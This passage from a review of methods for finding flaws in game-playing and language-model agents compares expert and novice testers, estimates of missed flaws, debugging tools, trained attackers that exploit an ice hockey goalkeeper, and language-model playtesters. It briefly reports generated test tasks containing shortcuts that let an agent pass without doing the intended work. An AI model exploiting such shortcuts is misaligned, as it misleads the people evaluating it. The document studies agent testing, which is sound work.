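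| Evaluators | Number of people | Average share found by one person |
|---|---|---|
| No usability expertise | 31 | 22% |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% |
| Specialists in both usability and this type of interface | 14 | 60% |

All three groups examined the same system, so the difference between them is much easier to attribute to expertise than a difference between papers would be. Knowing how to inspect an interface nearly doubled the average result, and knowing that type of interface raised it further. Combining inspection skill with knowledge of the game would probably also help people who test game-playing agents, but the size of the benefit may differ, because a usability specialist can understand a banking menu completely, while a Go expert may not understand why KataGo prefers a move.

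Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will recognise a failure when they see it. In an experiment by Basili and Selby, also cited by Itkonen and colleagues, participants recognised only 70% of the failures visible in their test results. People with similar expertise differ too. Nielsen and Landauer mention a correlation of 0.57 between the numbers of problems the same evaluators found in two interfaces, so some people were consistently better at it than others. The rule study had only seven people and the KataGo case had one strong player, so such differences could easily affect the results.

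### People with different problem-solving styles

Some of these differences may come from how people prefer to learn and use technology. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, studied 69 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play noughts and crosses on a board with nine columns and four rows, where four in a row wins. Charts showed how highly the agent rated each square. Participants predicted 17 of its moves over three games, and after each move they said whether they saw a flaw in its reasoning.

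A questionnaire asked about five aspects of their problem-solving style:

- why they use technology
- how confident they are with computers
- how they feel about the risk of trying unfamiliar features
- whether they gather a lot of information before acting
- whether they prefer to learn step by step or by tinkering

The tool's developers had revised it for people who avoid risk, are less confident with computers and want full information before they act. The revised version gave exact percentages for each square and listed the agent's five highest-rated moves. Thirty-four participants used the original and 35 used the revised version.

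The researchers mainly measured how well people understood the agent. They added points for correct statements and subtracted points for incorrect ones, using weights based on advice from the agent's creator. For example, a participant gained 11 points for saying the agent had missed a chance to win or block, and lost 15 for saying it was learning. The average score was 129 with the revised version and 109 with the original. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) on a one-tailed test, which considers only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

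Among people whose styles mostly matched those the team had in mind, the averages were 141 and 113. But with the original version, they already scored slightly above the average for all its users. The scores are therefore no evidence that the original design put them at a disadvantage, although the revised version may still have suited them better.

The scores also don't measure how many flaws people found, because participants could earn points for the same observation more than once and much of the score came from general statements about how the agent behaved. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of people who reported any of the three types of flaw in the scoring scheme. But people with the revised version were, for instance, more likely to notice that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and less likely to think that it played at random.

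Understanding the agent better didn't help people predict its moves. The revised version's list of five good moves came from the agent's previous turn, and some participants relied on it after the position had changed. For one move, 8 of the 35 people with the revised version predicted correctly, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original. A tester who trusts a prominent display too much could miss a flaw in the same way.

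Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of a tool, and none of their participants was an AI expert, so we can't use their study to compare the effects of problem-solving style and expertise. It does suggest that researchers who compare experts with novices should also record problem-solving styles, because a group of AI experts may contain more people who are confident with computers and like to experiment.

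### Did experts and novices use the same tool on the same agent?

None of the six cases compared the flaws that experts and novices found using the same tool on the same agent, and neither did the study by Hamid and colleagues. The StarCraft researchers came closest by comparing students with professional commentators on the same game. But both players were human, and the commentators had to explain the game live while the students could pause it. In Go, an expert beat KataGo and a novice reportedly couldn't, but they tried different attacks.

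*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) compared debugging methods rather than levels of expertise. Fifteen reinforcement-learning developers diagnosed 3.6 times as many faults with an automatic debugging tool as they did by hand. These were faults in the training process, such as an agent that stops exploring too early, not flaws in a finished agent's play. The result suggests that experienced developers miss many faults without help, but it does not show how novices would have done.

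The results for the AI students who wrote rules and the players who followed a review procedure can't be compared directly, even though both groups examined Tug of War agents of the same design. The students wrote an average of 18 rules each, and these players found the equivalent of 2.3 faults out of ten. A rule isn't a flaw, the researchers had exaggerated most of the faults that the players looked for, and the two groups had different instructions.

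Even a common measure wouldn't solve the problem, because the people and the tools changed together. Suppose both studies had counted flaws in the same way and produced these results:

| | Rule tool | Review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| AI students | 6 flaws | Not tested |
| Game players | Not tested | 3 flaws |

The AI students found six flaws with the rule tool, and the players found three with the review procedure, so either expertise or the tool could explain the whole difference equally well. Adding more people to the same two groups wouldn't help. Researchers would have to test students with the review procedure and players with the rule tool. Expertise would explain the whole difference if the students still found six flaws and the players three, and the tool would explain it if those numbers switched.

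### Estimating how much a group has missed

A team that has finished testing will want to know how many flaws remain. Nielsen and Landauer proposed a formula for usability problems and fitted it to the results of 11 studies. Suppose each person has a probability p of finding an average problem. One person misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share that at least one of them finds is:

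share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the banking system, the fitted value of p was 0.58 for people with both kinds of expertise and 0.21 for people with neither:

Three people with both: 1 − 0.42³ ≈ 93%

Eleven people with neither: 1 − 0.79¹¹ ≈ 93%

These percentages are shares of a total that Nielsen and Landauer also had to estimate, so they don't show that eleven novices can replace three experts. Fitting the formula to the novices' results gave a total of 12 problems, while fitting it to either specialist group's results gave 16, the number that evaluators had actually reported. The novices' 93% is therefore a share of a smaller total, which probably leaves out problems that novices rarely notice.

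Applying the formula to the rule study causes a more serious error. Each of the seven students covered an average of 6.7 of the 15 sub-categories of rule:

p = 6.7 / 15 ≈ 0.45

share found = 1 − (1 − 0.45)⁷ ≈ 98%

The apparent finding that the group missed only about 2% of the kinds of flaw is circular, because Lam and colleagues created the 15 sub-categories by sorting the rules that these same students had written. The students as a group were bound to cover every sub-category, and a kind of flaw that nobody thought of couldn't appear on the list.

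The formula can make a group's search look more complete when the group finds fewer kinds of flaw. Three of the sub-categories contain only one rule each. If nobody had written those three rules, the list would have had 12 sub-categories, and each student would have covered about 6.3 of them. Then p would be 0.52, and the formula would give more than 99%.

The true number of kinds could be much higher than 15. This table shows what the formula would give for three possible totals, if each student still covered 6.7 kinds and the group still covered 15:

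| Kinds that exist | p | Share according to the formula | Share the group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.45 | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.22 | 83% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.11 | 56% | 25% |

Even with the correct total, the formula could greatly overestimate the group's coverage. It assumes that all kinds of flaw are equally easy to find and that people's discoveries are independent. The students had similar training, saw the same tutorial and examined the same game, so they were likely to miss the same flaws.

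Usability researchers have seen the same kind of error in a study where more of the problems were known. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, describes a study in which 20 participants revealed 40 problems. Three randomly selected participants had found 25 of them. Their results alone gave an estimate of 0.59 for p, which implied about 27 problems in total, so the search looked nearly finished when 15 of the reported problems were still missing. With all 20 participants, p was 0.36.

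When many of the problems found in testing were each found by only one person, others probably remain undiscovered. In another of the studies that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, 15 people tested a set of office programs and revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. The researchers concluded that testing with more people would probably have revealed further problems, and they used their formula to estimate a total of 166. A team testing an agent can likewise check whether its members keep finding the same flaws or each find different ones. Repeated findings may mean that few flaws remain, but the members may also all be overlooking the same ones.

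The formula is easier to justify when researchers have a list of faults before anyone starts looking. Khanna and colleagues had a list of ten faults for the players who followed the review procedure. Those players had an average recall of 23%. If we treat this as p, seven players working independently would together find about 84% of the faults. This is a rough estimate, because recall included partly correct reports and some faults were harder to find than others. It also excludes errors in the agent that the researchers hadn't found themselves.

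## Which tool features helped, and what automated testers can take over

Better tools can help find more of an agent's flaws, as can recruiting more people. But most of the studies tested a whole tool or procedure at once, so they rarely show which features helped.

### The evidence for each feature

The tools supported seven jobs that a tester has to do. In a controlled comparison, some people had a feature and others had something else. In observed use, researchers described people working with a feature but made no such comparison. A proposal is a feature that designers suggested but didn't try with testers.

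| Job | Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Graph of the agent's estimated chance of winning | Observed use, five developers |
| Choosing where to look | Clips that the user requests, instead of clips that a program picks | Controlled comparison, 13 people |
| Stating an expectation | Query rules | Observed use, developers and seven students |
| Stating an expectation | Predicting the agent's action before seeing it | Observed use, because both groups in the controlled study did it |
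| Stating an expectation | Templates that generate similar rules | Proposal |
| Counting violations | Bar chart of matches at each decision point | Observed use |
| Linking a count to an example | Button that opens the matching branch and highlights the state | Observed use |
| Trying altered situations | Generated screens, instead of similar real ones | Controlled comparison, 60 people |
| Trying altered situations | Copies of a state with the lanes or players swapped | Observed use |
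| Recording findings | Review questions, labels and a fixed order of work | Controlled comparison, 65 people |
| Showing what remains unchecked | A measure of "testedness" | Proposal |

The review procedure combined several features, so its controlled comparison doesn't show which one helped. In the Space Invaders comparison, a program chose the screens for both groups, so the study tested the quality of the examples and not the effect of letting people try their own.

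Counting violations and opening an example probably work best together. From the count alone, a tester couldn't tell whether the 26,540 rises in base health were rises of six points or 300. Opening one large rise would show its size, but not whether it was a rare accident. Researchers could check this by hiding the examples from half of a group of testers, but nobody has reported doing so.

The templates that Lam and colleagues suggested would save testers from writing nearly identical rules. For example, one rule might be that a player can't have a type of unit in a lane without a building for it. With two players, three types of unit and two lanes, one template would produce all 12 versions of that rule (2 × 3 × 2). In the CheckList study, templates added little to the number of bugs that people found, so their main benefit may be thoroughness and speed.

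Lam and colleagues proposed a measure of testedness that would compare each part of a search tree with the parts already checked, so it would need a good definition of similarity. One Tug of War agent predicted very different chances of winning for two purchases that differed by a single Marine. A simple measure would rate the two predicted states as almost identical, so a tester who had checked one might skip the other.

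### Changing a step and running the agent again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers correct an error and rerun the agent. The Tug of War studies did not include this test. AGDebugger works on language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools such as a web browser. A developer can return to an earlier step, edit a message that one agent sent to another, and rerun everything after it.

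The agents in this study looked up facts rather than playing games. In one task, they had to find the 1977 New York Yankees player with the most walks and report his at-bats. Six people first diagnosed two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without editing for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, although five preferred the full tool. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before they edited anything, which left little time for editing to help.

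Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort the table by walks. Only two succeeded, both by editing an early message. Participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, so their ratings are weak evidence of how often it solved the problem.

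Randomness made the edits hard to judge, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose the agents would succeed in 30% of reruns without any edit. A useless edit would appear to work 30% of the time on a single try, but it would succeed in all five of five reruns only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). A developer therefore needs several reruns with the edit and several without it. Testing a correction would be easier in Tug of War, because its transition model is deterministic, so one corrected search could show whether an error changed the agent's choice.

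*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates a related test, again for language-model agents doing office, coding and research tasks instead of playing games. The program suggests a cause for a failure, then builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change other details. For example, if an agent calculates a total correctly but stops without saving the required report, the new tasks use different data or file formats but still require the agent to save a file. If there are at least three new tasks and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the program classifies it as a recurring behaviour of the agent.

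The program proposed 239 explanations and had time to start testing 119 of them:

| Result in the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| It recurred in some tasks, but in fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| The program tested fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough tests described an error that never recurred. Some of these explanations may have been right about the original task, and a random error may not have happened again. Still, this is a good reason to test a plausible explanation before acting on it.

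Automatic tests can also be faulty. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, basic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a language model reviewed the rest and rejected another 638. The most common defect, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The program therefore first has to establish that its own test distinguishes success from failure, which is the oracle problem again.

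### Measuring prediction or repair

An explanation tool can help people predict an agent's behavior without helping them find its flaws. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested people's predictions in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. Their tool draws a graph in which each node is a count, such as the number of ranged units the agent has or heavy units the opponent has. Each arrow shows the estimated effect of a change in one count on another. The estimates come from recorded games and are statistically adjusted for the other counts.

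Eight experienced strategy-game players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. In one, the opponent was preparing to build heavy units, and the players chose the agent's likely plan from eight options. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it. Each player worked both with and without the graph, on different questions. If each gave one answer per condition, as the totals suggest, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. An exact test for paired answers then gives a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence that the graph helped. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

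The conditions also differed in other ways, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the graph. Only players without the graph could move back through earlier states. They could also see scores for how much each feature had influenced the agent's action.

A player who correctly predicts what an agent will do hasn't necessarily found a flaw. The player may know that the agent will build ranged units without knowing whether this is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also say that their graphs describe the agent's behaviour and don't recover its internal reasoning. Such a graph can't show that a planning agent has made a false prediction if that prediction doesn't change how the agent plays.

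Rachum and colleagues propose to measure repair instead. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a language model that writes code a deliberately broken agent and one explanation tool. This coder could read the agent's program, use the explanation tool repeatedly, change the training settings and train the agent again. The benchmark would then score the repaired agent:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

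P is the agent's performance at its task, and P_sound is the performance of a version without the fault. The main score can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points and the sound one earns 100:

| Help given to the coder | Points after repair | Score | Difference from no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 60 | 0.50 | – |
| Tool A | 80 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Tool B | 40 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

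The difference matters more than the score, because a good coder may repair much of the damage just by reading the program. Tool B made the repair worse. Rachum and colleagues expect to find at least one such case, perhaps because a tool draws coders' attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also plan to give some coders a plain description of the fault. If those coders still can't restore full performance, the remaining difficulty is in repairing the fault rather than diagnosing it.

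Rachum and colleagues report no results in their proposal and leave the first trial to a follow-up paper. Even good scores might not carry over to people, because a language model reads a table of numbers differently from how a person reads a picture. A coder might also repair an agent by replacing unusual settings with common ones, without understanding what had been wrong. The researchers suggest comparing the coder's verdicts with those of about 12 people who know software engineering. Until then, they would use the benchmark to filter out weak tools, not to replace studies with people.

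### Training attackers that can't repeat each other

EvalXRL starts with an agent already known to be broken. Finding a failure is a separate job, which a program can partly do by learning to beat the agent, as KataGo's adversary did. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human playtesters normally look for ways to score too easily, and they have to repeat the search whenever developers change the goalkeeper or the game.

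Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two weaknesses. Of the 20 attackers the researchers trained independently, nine learned to score from the left with a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, and 11 learned to score from the right with a backhand. Developers would have to fix both weaknesses before they could expect further training to reveal others.

The researchers' method, RAID, trains attackers one after another and keeps a list of their strategies. An attacker doesn't earn a bonus for being original. It just gets no reward for a goal that resembles a strategy on the list:

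reward = 0 if the strategy resembles an earlier one; otherwise, the usual reward

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than 2 metres apart. Suppose the only strategy on the list is a backhand shot:

| New attacker's shot | Distance from the earlier position | Reward for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backhand | 1.5 m | None |
| Backhand | 3 m | Usual reward |
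| Snapshot | 1.5 m | Usual reward |

The attackers used the same controls as a human player and could act only once every five frames, so that people could copy what they did. Training ten attackers took 14 hours on one computer, and training 30 took 48 hours. Nineteen of the 30 met the minimum scoring rate of 10%, but only three of the last 11 did, which suggests this search was running out of good strategies.

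When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had found in hours-long manual sessions. The exploits were still there because the researchers had used an outdated version of the game. These matches are good evidence that the method can find the sort of weakness people look for. But the researchers don't say how many exploits the playtesters had found, so we can't calculate the method's recall. They also don't report a confirmed exploit that the playtesters had missed.

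RAID's list partly serves as a measure of testedness, because it steers each search away from what earlier searches found. But such a measure can miss behaviour it should have recorded. One attacker learned to shoot from two different places, depending on where it started. RAID stored only the average position, and about a third of the attacker's shots fell outside the 2-metre circle, so later attackers could still earn rewards for them. Other attackers scored without shooting, and the first version of the program failed to record this.

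People still have to decide which strategies are exploits. A shot that often scores may be a skill the designers want players to learn, and the attacker earns the same reward either way. People also have to verify repairs. Two runs of RAID with different random starting points found partly different strategies, so a strategy's absence from a new run doesn't prove a repair worked. Replaying the old attacker isn't enough either, because a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make it fail even if a person could still score the same way. Playtesters therefore have to copy the old strategy themselves and see whether it still works.

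### Language models as playtesters

Playtesters mostly look for bugs in the game itself, such as a character who gets stuck behind a rock, rather than flaws in an agent, such as a weak goalkeeper. Research on automating this work is older than language-model agents. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo, 2022) reviewed 166 papers and surveyed 12 game developers. All 12 developers regularly tested games by hand, none used scripts to play them, and they were sceptical about automated agents. The survey was tiny, but the broader review found that many proposed methods had no oracle (an automatic way to tell whether a test passed) or needed a person to judge the results afterwards.

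In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) gave both jobs to language models. Their playtester, Buddy, controls a character in an unpublished role-playing game with commands such as "talk to" and "go to". When something seems wrong, it records what it expected and what happened, much as a person does in an after-action review. A separate language model then judges the report.

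The researchers prepared 48 quest scenarios, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. In one example of the kind of bug they planted, a key item appears 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. Each model played all 96 versions:

| Model | Planted bugs found | Reports submitted | Reports confirmed | Other bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
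| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |

These are strong results for programs that had no training on the game and couldn't read its code. Astra and Argon had up to 45 minutes per scenario and the other two had 30, so the comparison between models isn't exact. No people tested the same scenarios. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, was also the judge, although as judge it had evidence that the playtesters lacked.

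The main reason not to apply these figures to flaws in game-playing agents is that the judge could read the game's code and the list of planted bugs, so it could check whether a quest was impossible to finish. You can't tell from a Go program's code which move it should have played. A language model might do well at spotting predictions that break a game's rules, because it can check them against those rules, but it would have much more trouble proving that a legal, plausible move was a mistake.

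Language models can also make repeated tests cheaper. After Buddy completes a quest, another model converts the recording into a script that replays the quest without using a language model. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes.

### Replacing testers or dividing the work

One argument for replacing human testers is cost. With one inexpensive model, Buddy completed the game's main quest for a median of $0.69, in runs that skipped combat. A studio could repeat these runs after every change, whereas a person would get tired and need to be paid for each session. People also miss a lot, even when they follow a good review procedure.

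Human testers may not always be better at explaining failures, either. Two people checked ProbeAgent's descriptions of 30 failures. On average they accepted 90%, and they rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that belonged to other failures. They judged whether each description fitted the failure, not whether it would help a developer make a repair. Still, ProbeAgent automates a task that developers of the Tug of War agent had to do entirely by hand.

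The case for dividing the work is stronger when a judgement depends on what the game's designers want. Playing the game can't establish whether a backhand from the right should be an easy way to score, because that is the designers' choice. A program might learn to predict their answers from past examples, but somebody has to supply those examples and revise them when the design changes. The hockey developers also had to specify how different two strategies had to be to count as separate discoveries.

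Different testers may also miss different flaws. Astra and Argon each found 31 planted bugs. Together, they could have found anywhere from 31 to all 48, depending on how many they had in common. People and programs may differ in what they miss too. They found six of the same exploits in NHL 26, but the KataGo attack shows that a program can find a flaw that many people have missed. None of these studies gave people, a program and a combined team the same agent and budget, so none measured the benefit of combining them.

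For now, a sensible division of work would leave long searches, counting and repeated tests to programs. A tester who knows the game would review one example of each suspected failure, decide whether it matters and describe it as a rule if possible. After a repair, the tester would try the old exploit by hand and a program would train a new attacker, because the exploit may survive in a form that only one of them can find.
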